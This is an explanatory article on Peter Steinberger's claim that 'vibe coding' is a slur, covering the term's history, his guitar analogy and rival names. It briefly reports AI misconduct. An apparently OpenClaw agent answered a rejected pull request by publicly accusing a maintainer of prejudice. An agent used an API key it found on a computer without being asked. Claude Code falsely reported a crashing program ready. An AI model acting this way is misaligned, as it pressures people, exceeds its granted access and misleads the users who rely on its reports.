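# Peter Steinberger's claim that "vibe coding" is a slur

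## The term "vibe coding" and the programmer who objects to it

Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who created the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, says "vibe coding" is a slur. He thinks the phrase makes programming with AI sound easy, when it is a skill that takes practice, like playing the guitar.

Peter Steinberger called "vibe coding" a slur in two podcast interviews in February 2026, a year after the phrase caught on. By then people were using it both for a deliberately careless way of working with AI and for almost any programming in which AI writes the code. Whether it is an insult depends largely on which meaning the speaker intends.

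### What a coding agent does

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer code from a description in ordinary English. At first, programmers mostly used them through a chat window, copying the code into their own files and running it to see whether it worked. A coding agent is an LLM with access to a project's files and a command line, so it can edit the files itself, run the program, read any errors and try again. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. Cursor, which comes up often in early discussions of vibe coding, is a code editor with an agent built in.

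In a mid-2025 workshop, Steinberger used AI to build a small Mac program that would display how much he had spent on Cursor that month. He describes the session in *The future of vibe coding*, a write-up that Google's Gemini model condensed from the video. He first dictated his ideas to Gemini, which turned them into a written specification, and he asked a second Gemini chat what was still unclear in it. Then he pasted the finished specification into Cursor and told the agent to build the program. The agent planned its steps, created the files and wrote the code. The program crashed on its first launch, so Steinberger gave the crash log to OpenAI's o3, which found and fixed the fault within minutes.

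A later fault took more human work. The program kept failing to fetch spending data, so Steinberger compared its requests with those sent by Cursor's website. The website counted months from zero, which made May month 4, but his program requested month 5. He pasted screenshots of the mismatch into the chat, and the agent changed the calculation. After about three hours, the Mac program mostly worked. The models had written roughly 5,000 lines of code for it, and Steinberger had written none.

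Agents can also write tests, which are short programs that run one part of the software and check the result. When a test fails, the agent can often use the failure to find its own mistake.

On GitHub, the website where OpenClaw and many other open-source projects keep their code, people propose changes by sending pull requests. The site displays the proposed edits as a "diff", which marks the removed and added lines. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, then accepts, rejects or reworks the request. When OpenClaw could only relay WhatsApp messages, a contributor sent in code to connect it to the chat service Discord. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger recalls thinking that this did not fit the project at all, debating it with himself and finally accepting it.

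In 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed an AI-generated request for a minor speed improvement. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported that the account behind the request was apparently an OpenClaw agent. The account responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

Code review means reading a change before accepting it. Reviewers look for errors and security holes, and the review also ensures that someone other than the author understands the new code. Coding agents disrupt this practice because they can add thousands of lines that nobody has read, whereas a person who types a program by hand has read it at least once.

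### Karpathy's post

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, called that last possibility "vibe coding". In January 2023 he had posted that English was the hottest new programming language. Two years later he wrote on X of "a new kind of coding" in which one gives in to the vibes and can "forget that the code even exists". *Word: vibecoding, vibe coding* (O'Toole, 2025), written for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives the post's timestamp as 2 February 2025.

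In the rest of the post, which Willison (2025) reproduced in full four days later, Karpathy said he spoke his requests to Cursor through speech-recognition software and barely touched the keyboard. He asked for trivial things, such as halving the padding on a sidebar, because he was too lazy to look for the right line himself. He always pressed "Accept All" and no longer read the diffs. He pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it did not, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could follow without reading it carefully.

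Karpathy called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and added that it was not really coding. The post was light in tone, and in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) he referred to it as a "shower of thoughts tweet". It also did not describe how he normally worked. He told Willison soon afterwards that he rarely vibe coded completely. More often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces fitted together. Willison's *Semantic Diffusion* preserves that reply, along with the picture Karpathy chose to illustrate true vibe coding, which shows a dog inspecting a car engine with no idea what it is doing.

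### The narrow sense and the broad sense

In Karpathy's narrow sense, vibe coding means having an AI write code and accepting it without reviewing it. In February 2026, for example, Willison vibe coded his own Mac presentation app the night before he was due to give a talk at an informal conference. If such an app fails, the person who made it bears the consequences.

In the broad sense, vibe coding is any programming in which an AI writes the code, whether or not a person reviews it. Business Insider's report on Steinberger's objection, *OpenClaw creator says 'vibe coding' has become a slur* (2026), uses the term this way. It defines vibe coding as prompting AI to generate code and applies the term to the making of OpenClaw, a program with a very large public following. This definition does not depend on whether Steinberger read the code.

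People began to associate "vibe coding" with ease early on. On 27 February 2025, less than four weeks after Karpathy's post, the New York Times published an article by Kevin Roose, a reporter who said he could not write a line of Python, JavaScript or C++. Roose had built several small tools for himself, including an app that suggested what to pack for his son's school lunch based on the contents of his fridge. He told readers that they did not need to know how to code, and that an idea and a little patience were usually enough. That is a fair account of what an amateur can do with a small personal tool, but it also linked the term to people with no training in programming, whereas Karpathy had been describing an expert programming for fun.

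Willison tried to keep the term narrow. In *Will the future of software development run on vibes?*, he wrote on 6 March 2025 that a programmer who had an LLM write every line, but had reviewed, tested and understood all of it, was using the LLM as a "typing assistant", not vibe coding. The broad sense of the term counts this as vibe coding too.

Willison (2025) set out the full complaint on 19 March in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. He objected that people were applying the term to all code written with AI help, which diluted it and gave a false impression of what responsible AI-assisted programming could achieve. His own rule for production software, which other people rely on, was never to add code he could not explain to somebody else. He was just as worried that "vibe coding" would become a negative term for irresponsible work, because he liked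 vibe coding. He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments, thought it the best way for experienced developers to build an intuition for what LLMs can do, and welcomed the prospect of millions of people making their own tools. His conditions were that bugs would do little harm, that passwords and private data were handled carefully, and that no outside service could charge an unlimited amount.

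Willison attributed the drift to "semantic diffusion", a phrase that the software author Martin Fowler coined in 2006. Someone gives a word a good definition, but as the word becomes popular, it spreads to people who never saw the definition, and they pass it on with a weaker meaning.

By 1 May Willison had found two forthcoming books with "vibe coding" in the title, both about professional engineering. One, by Gene Kim and Steve Yegge, promised in its subtitle to teach "production-grade software". In *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what "vibe coding" means*, Willison (2025) called this exactly what vibe coding is not. The other, by Addy Osmani, later became *Beyond Vibe Coding*. Willison conceded that he had lost. He was most disappointed that the phrase was no longer free for a book he thought people needed, a guide to vibe coding for those who will never become programmers.

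Kim and Yegge had also noticed problems with the term. In a talk that their publisher, IT Revolution, put online, one of them complained that people had read Karpathy's post and concluded that AI coding works the way he described. The speaker also mentioned a principal at GitLab, a company that makes tools for software teams, who had told her team not to vibe code. That ban makes sense only if the term is meant narrowly, because in the broad sense it would forbid coding agents altogether.

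Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year in November 2025. The Independent's *What does vibe coding mean?* reports that Collins's lexicographers, who track usage in a collection of 24 billion words, had seen a surge in the term's use since February. The Jordan Times' *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary* quotes Collins's definition, which covers software development that "turns natural language into computer code using AI". The definition does not mention the unread diffs or the throwaway projects. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, also used Karpathy's phrase loosely, as a name for the general trend of coding with AI assistants.

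The loose use of "vibe coding" mattered more as agents improved. Writing in May, Fowler (2026) observed in *Vibe Coding* that since the previous November many programmers had been letting LLMs write all of their code, while still reviewing it and caring about its structure. The broad sense of the term had covered a fairly marginal practice in early 2025, but a year later it covered the everyday work of many professionals, even though the term was coined for programming without looking at the code. Fowler thought reviewed and unreviewed LLM coding should be distinguished because they have different consequences. Unread code is more likely to leak sensitive data or to misbehave without the user noticing, and it becomes hard to modify, even for an LLM.

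### Peter Steinberger

Steinberger was a professional programmer long before vibe coding. He grew up in rural Austria, studied software engineering at the Vienna University of Technology and worked in Silicon Valley as a senior iPhone software engineer, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). His company, PSPDFKit, began when he tried to help a friend display a PDF on an iPad. It sold a component that other firms, including Dropbox and IBM, built into their own apps, and he has said that the code ended up on a billion devices.

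Steinberger sold his shares after about 13 years, though accounts of the date conflict. Roytburg puts the exit in 2023, Steinberger's GitHub profile gives 2021, and in spring 2025 he wrote that three years had passed. He is consistent about how it affected him. In *Finding My Spark Again*, he describes himself as "very broken" at the end, with little left once the company was gone. He went to parties and therapy, took ayahuasca and moved to another country, but none of it helped much.

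Returning to programming did help. In April 2025 Steinberger set out to build a tool for analysing Twitter and found that AI could now handle the repetitive parts of the code. It also let him build for the web, although his experience was in Apple software. He did not yet object to the term "vibe coding". In *A New Beginning*, he used it to describe his whole sabbatical, meaning that he had followed his curiosity without deadlines, and a few months later he advertised the Mac workshop as pure "vibe coding". He came to object to the term after that, and to prefer the name "agentic engineering".

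OpenClaw started in November 2025 as an hour's work. Steinberger wanted to reach his computer from his phone, so he wrote a small program that passed incoming WhatsApp messages to Claude Code and sent back the answers. On a trip to Marrakesh he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message, which he had never built it to handle, and it replied anyway. The agent had inspected the unlabelled file, recognised it as audio, converted it, and had it transcribed using a key for OpenAI's services that it found on his computer. OpenClaw is now a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. *Agents Unleashed* lists managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders among its uses. Codex wrote most of the code under Steinberger's direction.

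The project changed its name several times in about two months. It began as WhatsApp Relay, then became Clawd and Clawdbot, puns on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic asked for a change, and a 5 a.m. brainstorm with users produced Moltbot, which Steinberger never liked. While he was renaming the accounts, cryptocurrency promoters seized the old names within seconds and used them to spread malware. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he came close to deleting everything. The project became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, when, according to the announcement on its site, it had more than 100,000 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects that interest them. Interest had fallen sharply by the time OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August. *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put new stars at about 800 a week, compared with 5,900 a day in February and March.

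News broke on 15 February 2026 that Steinberger was joining OpenAI (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenClaw went to an independent foundation. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes his blog post, which described his next aim as "an agent that even my mum can use". Romain Huet, an OpenAI employee, conducted the later of Steinberger's two interviews about vibe coding, which came out that month on OpenAI's podcast. By then Steinberger worked for the company that makes Codex, so he had a commercial as well as a personal stake in how people regard programming with it.

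## What Steinberger said and the argument behind it

Episode 491 of the Lex Fridman Podcast came out first. Steinberger recorded it in the first half of February 2026, while he was still weighing job offers. A little over an hour in, Fridman described a graph from one of Steinberger's essays. It shows programmers starting with short requests to an AI, moving on to elaborate setups with eight agents and a library of custom commands, and then returning to short requests. Steinberger calls the elaborate stage the "agentic trap". He said he had seen it in many people who were new to the tools and had perhaps started vibe coding, then added, "I actually think vibe coding is a slur."

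Fridman asked whether he preferred "agentic engineering". Steinberger said yes, and that he tells people he does agentic engineering, "and then maybe after 3:00 AM I switch to vibe coding". The next day, he said, he has regrets and cleans up the mess. The exchange also appears in the highlights that open the episode, where the transcript has him calling "wipe coding" a slur.

He said critics miss that working with agents is a skill to learn like any other, just as people have to play with a guitar before they can make good music. He compared some people who dislike AI and try it once to someone who sits down at a piano, plays it once, hears that it sounds bad and decides that "the piano's shit".

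OpenAI published the other interview on 24 February, as the first episode of a video series called "Builders Unscripted". According to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), a written summary of the 31-minute conversation, Romain Huet recorded it just before Steinberger joined OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026), a translation of the whole interview, shows that a question about Steinberger's GitHub profile led to the remark. Huet had looked at the profile that morning and found nearly 90,000 contributions to more than 120 projects in a year. The profile's activity chart, where darker squares mean busier days, was almost white for the first half of the year but dark green in October and November, and Huet asked what had happened.

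Steinberger answered that the models and the tools around them had improved, and that he now understood better how to use them. He then turned to people who "write software the old way" and said that "the old way is going to go away". He said these people call his kind of work vibe coding, and added, "I think vibe coding is a slur". TeamDay's *Peter Steinberger* has the fullest English wording of his next remarks. In them, he said that such people try AI without understanding that it is a skill, and compared this to picking up a guitar, when "you're not going to be good at the guitar in the first day".

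Most people who know the remark probably know it from Business Insider, where Henry Chandonnet reported it on 25 February. *OpenClaw creator says 'vibe coding' has become a slur* differs from the interview in two small ways. Steinberger said that the term is a slur, not that it had become one. The explanation that the term "implies ease" is Chandonnet's paraphrase, which is reasonable, since someone who doesn't see that something is a skill presumably thinks it is easy, but Steinberger's complaint was about people who give up on the tools too soon. Wallstreetcn's introduction to its translation distorted the remark more, changing "vibe coding" to "VIP coding" and describing it as Steinberger's name for programmers who still write code by hand.

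### Which use of the term he objects to

Steinberger's objection differs slightly between the two interviews. With Fridman, he treated "vibe coding" as a fair name for careless work, including his own, which is close to Karpathy's narrow sense. Earlier in the episode, Fridman had said that Steinberger "vibe-coded" a conversion of VibeTunnel ("Viptunnel" in the transcript), his program for using a computer's command line through a web browser. Steinberger said "Yeah" and explained how he did it.

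When he spoke with Huet, Steinberger objected to a label other programmers put on him. He did not mention doing any vibe coding himself.

The two positions are compatible. On this reading, Steinberger can vibe code at times and accept the term in its narrow sense, but still object when people use it broadly and make careful work sound careless. Willison made much the same complaint a year earlier, but he blamed loose usage, while Steinberger blames hostile programmers.

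Hostile programmers weren't the only people who shaped the term, though. Karpathy coined it affectionately, and many of the people who broadened its meaning were enthusiasts, including publishers with books to sell. Steinberger himself was still using it approvingly in 2025.

"Slur" is a strong word for "vibe coding". In its strictest current sense, a slur insults people for belonging to a group, usually an ethnic, religious or sexual one, whereas vibe coding is something people do, often by choice and with pride. "Pejorative", meaning a word that expresses contempt or disapproval, is more exact. "Slur" also has a milder sense, as in a slur on someone's reputation, and Steinberger's remark makes good sense if he meant that calling his work vibe coding is a slur on his competence. Even then, whether the term is an insult depends on who is speaking and about what. The term has picked up some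 of people's dislike of the practice. In September 2026, the technology site Engadget published an explainer titled *What is vibe coding and why does it get so much hate?* (Bonifacic, 2026). Chandonnet's "has become" therefore fits the history of the term better than Steinberger's "is".

### The argument

Steinberger's argument can be pieced together from both interviews, with Chandonnet's paraphrase filling a gap. He argues that people try programming with AI once, get poor results and blame the tool, though nobody decides guitars are useless after a bad first day of playing. Beginners do badly because they lack practice, so programming with AI must be a skill. The term "vibe coding" suggests that no skill is involved, so it belittles people who have spent months learning to do it.

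Steinberger's point about blaming the tool is the most convincing part of his argument. One bad session is weak evidence against a tool that takes time to learn, and he can explain what newcomers are likely to get wrong. For example, an agent starts each session without any information about the project, so a newcomer who gives it no directions may get a poor answer that a few pointers would have prevented.

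A bad first day is not enough to show that programming with AI is a skill, because a bad tool would produce one too. We know the guitar is not at fault because we have heard people play it well. The equivalent evidence for AI would be people who get much better results than beginners do from the same agent. Steinberger's main example is himself. He told Fridman that he had spent an "ungodly" amount of time over the past year playing, learning and building little things, and that he could not have produced as much even a few months earlier.

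His record is impressive, but it does not show how much of his improvement came from practice. "Every step of the way, I got better, the agents got better", he told Fridman, and he gave Huet the same two reasons for the many contributions his chart shows in autumn. Someone with no practice would also have got more out of November's agents than April's. The chart also measures how much he contributed, not how good the software was. Separating the effect of practice from that of better tools requires comparing people who use the same tools at the same time, as some of the studies discussed later try to do.

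The people Steinberger criticises are experienced programmers, but using agents is a different skill. Fridman said he had seen world-class programmers dismiss agents, and he suspected that their ability was almost a burden to them. In the comparison, they are accomplished pianists who have picked up a guitar. Steinberger, who has been through something similar, told Huet that moving from a field where you are an expert to an unfamiliar one is painful, because you know how to build a system but lack the basic knowledge to do it.

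But much of Steinberger's skill with agents comes from his years of programming without them. He can tell an agent where to look because he understands how the system fits together. He managed engineers at PSPDFKit, so he is used to accepting code he would have written differently. If this background explains much of his success, AI programming is still skilled work, but a novice will not catch up just by spending more hours with an agent.

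The claim about ease also needs qualifying, because programming with AI is easy to start. For the record producer Rick Rubin, who built an interactive book called *The Way of Code* with Anthropic's Claude, this is the whole attraction. In an interview quoted in Kump's *The Three-Chord Theory of AI* (2026), Rubin said that punk let people say something without expertise, and that vibe coding is "the punk rock of coding". He accepts the implication that Chandonnet attributes to the term, but means it as praise. An Irish Times column criticises such comparisons in its headline, *Attempts to pass AI off as punk rock are deeply bleak* (2026).

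Steinberger agrees with Rubin more than the word "slur" suggests. He told Fridman that agents had made software steadily easier to write, and that every first pull request was "a win for our society", however bad the code. He spoke fondly of a design agency owner who had never had custom software before and now had about 25 small web services for the business, which worked, though the owner did not know how.

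The remaining objection is that getting started is different from doing the work well. A beginner can learn three guitar chords in a weekend and still be years away from playing well. Similarly, "vibe coding" describes a beginner's first attempts, and it becomes misleading when people use it for the work of someone who has been practising for a year.

### Limits of the guitar comparison

A bad line of code can go unnoticed for months, whereas a guitarist and everyone else in the room hear a wrong note at once. One of the design agency owner's 25 web services may be exposing client records, but from the outside they would look the same as if all 25 were in perfect order.

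Steinberger has run into this with OpenClaw. He built its web server for debugging and intended it for use only on a trusted private network. Some users put it on the open internet despite the warnings in his documentation, and security researchers then pointed out that it had no login restrictions. The problem received the maximum severity score of 10. Steinberger protested that he had not built the server for that purpose, which is a fair defence of the original design. But he could not have noticed the problem by using the server himself on his own network.

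WSJ's *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026) describes the same concern on a larger scale. Armin Ronacher and Mario Zechner, two programmers whose software contributed to the craze for AI agents, worry about "vibe slop", poor software that people produce by prompting an AI instead of designing and testing it. The headline includes the warning that "eventually it will catch up to us".

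Mistakes that people discover late matter to Steinberger's argument because practice works best when people can tell what they did wrong. Someone who plays the guitar every day for a year will almost certainly improve, but a year of prompting an agent may instead make someone very quick at producing software with hidden faults, and feel just as accomplished. Even in the 3 a.m. story, the regrets come the next day. Steinberger also warned Fridman that adding a feature takes only a prompt but that "oftentimes you pay a price that you don't even realize". Tests reveal some of these mistakes sooner, but only the ones that a person or agent thought to test for.

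Unlike a guitar, coding agents also keep changing, so some of what a user learns about them stops being useful. Steinberger used to find it helpful to tell models to take their time, because they rushed as they neared the limit on how much text they could handle at once. GPT-5.3 Codex partly fixed this, which made the instruction less useful.

The VibeTunnel conversion is a better example, because the early failure seems to have been largely due to the tool. Part of the program used too much memory, and Steinberger wanted to move it to Rust, a language suited to efficient software. All his attempts to have an AI do it "failed miserably". Four or five months later he chose Zig, a language he considered even more experimental, typed a one-line request and left Codex to run for about six hours. It got the conversion right except for one small detail. Steinberger had become more experienced in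 the meantime, but writing a one-line request did not require much experience.

A programmer who tried an agent in early 2025 and found it unreliable may therefore have been right. Steinberger told Huet that the first coding tools he used succeeded only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, but they thrilled him because he could see what they might make possible. Another programmer could reasonably have decided to wait, given the same success rate. Keeping the same opinion for a year without trying an agent again would be a mistake, and correcting it takes a newer model as much as more practice.

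Finally, a beginner on the guitar has to play every note, whereas a coding agent writes most of the code. Steinberger described his own first day to Huet. He gathered the files of a half-finished project he had abandoned during his burnout into one 1.5-megabyte document, had Gemini turn it into a 400-line specification, gave that to Claude Code and typed "build". Claude Code worked for hours on a second screen and then reported that the program was ready for real users, but the program crashed. Steinberger connected Playwright, a tool that lets software operate a web browser, so that the agent could test the login itself, and an hour later the program ran. He called the result "the worst slop", but it gave him goosebumps and he could not sleep that night.

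Nobody gets that far on their first day with a guitar. Steinberger knew enough to give the agent a way to check its own work, which supports his claim that skill helps, but he also got a working program from a crude request. His experience as a manager may be the better comparison. A new manager with capable staff can get something done in the first week, but the difference between good and bad management takes longer to show.

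### OpenAI's interest in the interview

OpenAI had good reasons to publish the conversation. It had just hired Steinberger, and he said on camera that he trusted Codex more than any other tool to build what he wanted. Stellar Moments reads the episode as a recruitment story about the kind of builder OpenAI wants and the tool that makes their work possible. Huet ended by telling Steinberger how much everyone at OpenAI loved his work, so he was unlikely to ask hard questions about his guitar comparison.

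The argument is convenient for a company that sells coding agents, because it implies that customers who get poor results should keep using the product. That is a reason to want better evidence than Steinberger's word, but not a reason to think OpenAI gave him the argument. He had made it to Fridman before taking the job, without tying it to Codex. In that conversation he called Anthropic's Opus the best general-purpose model and said that a "skilled driver" could get good results from any of the latest models.

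OpenAI also had a reason to want the opposite message. In Every's *How OpenAI's Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, host Dan Shipper observed that OpenAI used to aim Codex at professional engineers and leave vibe coding to ChatGPT, but had now advertised Codex to a much broader audience during the Super Bowl. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that people had downloaded the new Codex app more than a million times in its first week. Many of those people presumably hoped that programming with AI would be easy, and few companies would tell such a broad audience that their product takes a year of practice.

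## How others responded and what they would call it

Few people seem to have responded to Steinberger's remark itself. It doesn't appear to have started its own discussion on Reddit, X or Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and the direct responses come from small, friendly websites. The blog VibecodedThis called his comment the funniest moment of the Fridman interview, which is a fair reading, since he followed it with a joke about his own 3 a.m. habits. TeamDay's *OpenClaw* took him more seriously. Its summary of the interview is subtitled "Why Agentic Engineering Beats Vibe Coding", although Steinberger had admitted to doing both. OpenClawAI, a blog for people who use OpenClaw, picked up the point about practice from the later interview. It advised readers to expect rough first attempts and to treat building with AI like any other skill.

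Chandonnet's article, *OpenClaw creator says 'vibe coding' has become a slur*, reported the remark alongside Andrew Ng's criticism of the term and a new name from Karpathy. Neither man was responding to Steinberger. Ng had criticized the term about nine months earlier, and Karpathy had suggested the new name three weeks before the article came out, in a post marking the anniversary of his original one.

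Another of Steinberger's lines spread much further. He posted that people should stop prompting their coding agents and instead design loops that prompt the agents. By 26 June 2026 Ng was calling "loop engineering" a hot buzzphrase in his newsletter, The Batch (2026), and he traced it to posts by Steinberger and by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code.

### People who already disliked the term

People were already complaining about the term "vibe coding" in March 2025, a month after Karpathy coined it. A blog post from that month, which a user called cumo shared on Hacker News, was titled *I so hate the phrase "vibe coding"*. One reply was "I think most people do."

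Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google Brain scientist, called the name "unfortunate" at a software conference that May, according to Slashdot's *Andrew Ng Says Vibe Coding is a Bad Name*. He said it misled people into thinking they could "just go with the vibes", accepting one suggestion and rejecting the next. He described coding with AI as "a deeply intellectual exercise" that left him exhausted by the end of the day. Ng and Steinberger agree that the work is harder than it sounds, but Ng was concerned about newcomers who take the name literally, whereas Steinberger was annoyed by programmers who look down on the work. Ng's complaint is easier to defend, because a name can mislead people even when nobody means it as an insult.

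The complaint most like Steinberger's came from a user of Cursor's forum with very little programming experience, who objected in *"Vibe Coding" is a stupid name* that the term implies a passive process. This user had watched expert coders mock AI-assisted programming and suspected that the experts lacked skill with the tools. On this account, experts can fix faults by hand, while people who can't program gain some of their skill from having to manage the agent in other ways, such as better prompts and written rules. The term would then belittle amateurs as well, though this is only one person's view of their own success.

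O'Brien (2025), in *Engineers buck against 'vibe-coding' label*, reported for the Associated Press that other engineers were also rejecting the term and saying that the humans behind the code are still responsible for it. Kennedy, in *It's not vibe coding*, explains sceptics' poor results much as Steinberger does. Sceptics send quick requests to free or cheap models and are disappointed, while professionals spend hours planning before they send anything. But Kennedy's professionals also pay more than $100 a month for their tools, so a sceptic might get better results by paying for a better model, without learning anything.

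Some critics object to the word "vibe". madewithlove's *Stop calling it vibe coding*, from a software consultancy's blog, describes a first meeting at which someone from a new client asked how to prevent people from vibe coding. The consultant replied, "Why would you prevent them?" The post blames the name, arguing that a technology chief who hears it pictures a junior programmer shipping whatever ChatGPT returns, and dismisses the tools without trying them. A consultancy that sells this kind of work would probably prefer a more respectable name for it. The client's question was also sensible if it referred to vibe coding in the narrow sense, as the GitLab principal's ban did, so the two people may have been talking about different things.

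Dan Hon makes a similar complaint in *It's all vibes, until it's not* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention. Hon writes that "vibe" makes the work sound careless and throwaway, when vibe coding is only one end of a continuum with formal specifications and tests at the other. Hon compares it to Visual Basic, which let people with little training build programs in the 1990s by dragging parts around a screen. The programs were often bad, but the usual alternative was no program at all. Hon also compares it to home improvement, where anyone can buy tools and start using them, and the result may be useful or may kill someone. This comparison suits software better than the guitar comparison does, because bad wiring can stay hidden behind a wall for years.

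### Karpathy and Cherny

Karpathy proposed a new name for the work on 4 February 2026, in a post that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many people had tried to find a better name for the professional version, and that his current favourite was "agentic engineering". Like Steinberger, he said the work takes skill, but without complaining about the term "vibe coding". He chose "engineering" because "there is an art & science and expertise to it", according to Briefly's *The guy who coined 'vibe-coding' says the next big thing*.

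Several later articles credit Karpathy with coining "agentic engineering", but he had only called the name his favourite. Steinberger used it first. Willison's blog lists his 2025 essay *Just Talk To It—the no-bs Way of Agentic Engineering*.

Karpathy explained the distinction at an investors' event that spring. In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he says vibe coding raises the floor because anyone can now make software, while agentic engineering is about "preserving the quality bar of what existed before in professional ...". Professionals may work faster, but they are "still responsible" for the result and must not introduce security holes. He thinks people who are very good at this get far more than a tenfold speed-up, but he offered this as an impression, without measurements.

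Karpathy's example of what can go wrong was MenuGen, an app he had vibe coded that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payments company. The agent's code matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used a different address for each would have paid and received no credits. Someone testing the app with one address would never have noticed. Karpathy concluded that a human has to understand the design well enough to insist on a permanent ID for each user.

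Karpathy also posted an AI-written summary of the talk, which MarketNews reproduces. The summary is stricter and includes inspecting diffs and writing tests among the agentic engineer's duties. Steinberger ships some code without reading it, so he and Karpathy may not mean quite the same thing by "agentic engineering".

Karpathy still uses the old term. He told the same audience that in December he noticed he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the model's code. He said he trusted the model more and more, and now had a folder full of side projects and was "just vibe coding all the time".

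Cherny once used the term in much the same way. Briefly's *Claude Code's creator explains the limits of vibe coding* quotes him in 2025 recommending it for throwaway code and prototypes. "I do this all the time," he said, but added that some code has to be maintainable and some needs thought about every line. By May 2026 he was tired of the phrase, he told Business Insider at Anthropic's developer conference. dev.ua's *Claude Code creator is annoyed by the term "vibecoding"* reports second-hand that he thought it had become too frivolous for an industry that makes billions of dollars. So he was more concerned with the dignity of the business than with the dignity of the people doing the work. Anthropic, his employer, sells one of the leading coding agents, and Karpathy announced that month that he was joining the company too.

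### The Business Insider survey

Business Insider then asked its readers for a better name. The request drew far more attention than Steinberger's remark had. A post by fubarx on the discussion site Lemmy, *Claude Code's creator is sick of the phrase 'vibe coding.'*, linked to the request and collected 157 comments.

Business Insider's *Our survey about vibe coding became a vent session* (2026) reports a few hundred responses, a clear majority of which mocked the practice. Readers most often suggested calling it "slop", with variations such as "slopcoding", "slopmaxxing" and "Slop as a Service". Others offered "vulnerability creation", "garbage generation" and, with their jobs in mind, "unemployment". Friendlier suggestions included "prompt coding", "token shaping" and "agentic engineering".

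People chose whether to take the survey, and those who hate AI had an obvious reason to do so. The survey therefore can't show how common that opinion is among programmers, or even among Business Insider's readers. But some of the critics must have tried the tools, because critics were a clear majority of respondents and about half of all respondents had vibe coded in the previous six months. One reader proposed the name "prompt and pray" after using AI to make what they called a "garbage version" of two simple video games.

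Some of the responses support Steinberger. One reader had never used a vibe coding tool "because I actually know how to write code", which is the attitude he complained about. But these readers had been invited to name the practice themselves, and many chose ruder names, such as "slopcoding", next to which "vibe coding" is hardly a slur. They objected to AI-written code itself, and would probably think no better of it under the name "agentic engineering".

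Cherny didn't adopt any of the suggestions. He could accept "autocoding" and "agentic engineering", but he thought neither had the right ring.

### The case for keeping "vibe coding"

O'Reilly's *We Keep Renaming AI Coding. Here's What I'd Call It* defends "vibe coding" as a really good name for one way of working, in which a programmer prompts, looks at the result and prompts again. The writer teaches it as a creative way to produce a lot of code, but is annoyed when people apply the name to all programming with AI, because developers may then assume that whatever the AI produces is finished.

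The writer once vibe coded an app to track a local bus in Brooklyn. It worked on the first try, except that the AI had used the wrong stop and the app was predicting buses in the opposite direction, which was a minor nuisance for a personal app.

Fowler has another reason to keep the term. Vibe coding requires no programming knowledge, which makes it ideal for people who want to build something for their own use. They need a name for what they do, and "agentic engineering" doesn't fit because they are not engineers and don't claim to be. Researchers also use "vibe coding" without contempt. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed more than eight hours of video of people programming this way and presented it as an emerging form of programming.

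People who use the term fondly, as Karpathy and Willison do, can't control how others understand it. A programmer who says "I vibe coded this" may mean it was a fun experiment, but a client may take it to mean the programmer is careless with everything.

### The proposed names

The alternatives differ in how much work they cover and in how they make the people doing it look.

| Name | What it includes | Whom it flatters |
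|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding (narrow sense) | AI-written code that nobody reviews | People who program for fun, with or without training |
| Agentic engineering | Directing agents while answering for the quality | Professionals who want credit for expertise |
| Vibe engineering | Much the same work | Professionals who don't mind a joke |
| AI-assisted engineering | Engineering with any amount of help from AI | Engineers, with the AI as their helper |
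| AI-driven development | Everything from vibe coding to large teams of agents | Anyone who builds software with AI |
| Coding | All programming | Nobody in particular |

In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) proposed the term "vibe engineering" on 7 October, not entirely seriously, for the way experienced professionals work faster with LLMs while staying "proudly and confidently accountable" for the software. OpenAI apparently took it up that December for its *Virtual Event*, a demonstration of Codex, though it conceded in the announcement that the label was not perfect. Romain Huet, who later interviewed Steinberger, was one of the two presenters.

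Willison meant "vibe engineering" for people who do not neglect the engineering, but the name keeps the word "vibe", which made their work sound careless. The software engineer Sergey Tselovalnikov had pointed out this weakness months before Willison proposed the name. In the essay behind Slashdot's *'There is No Vibe Engineering'*, he argued that vibe coding hides a program's inner workings, so the person prompting will inevitably neglect the engineering.

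In *Agentic Engineering*, Osmani rejected the term "vibe engineering", writing that a technology chief would look concerned if told that you were "vibe engineering" the company's payment system. He liked "agentic engineering" because it sounds serious and describes what happens, with agents doing most of the typing and a person acting as architect and reviewer. Gutowska (2026) wrote in *What is agentic engineering?*, an IBM explainer published before the end of February, that the industry needed terminology closer to professional practice. On 23 February Willison, who had proposed "vibe engineering", added a note to his proposal saying that "agentic engineering" seemed to be winning.

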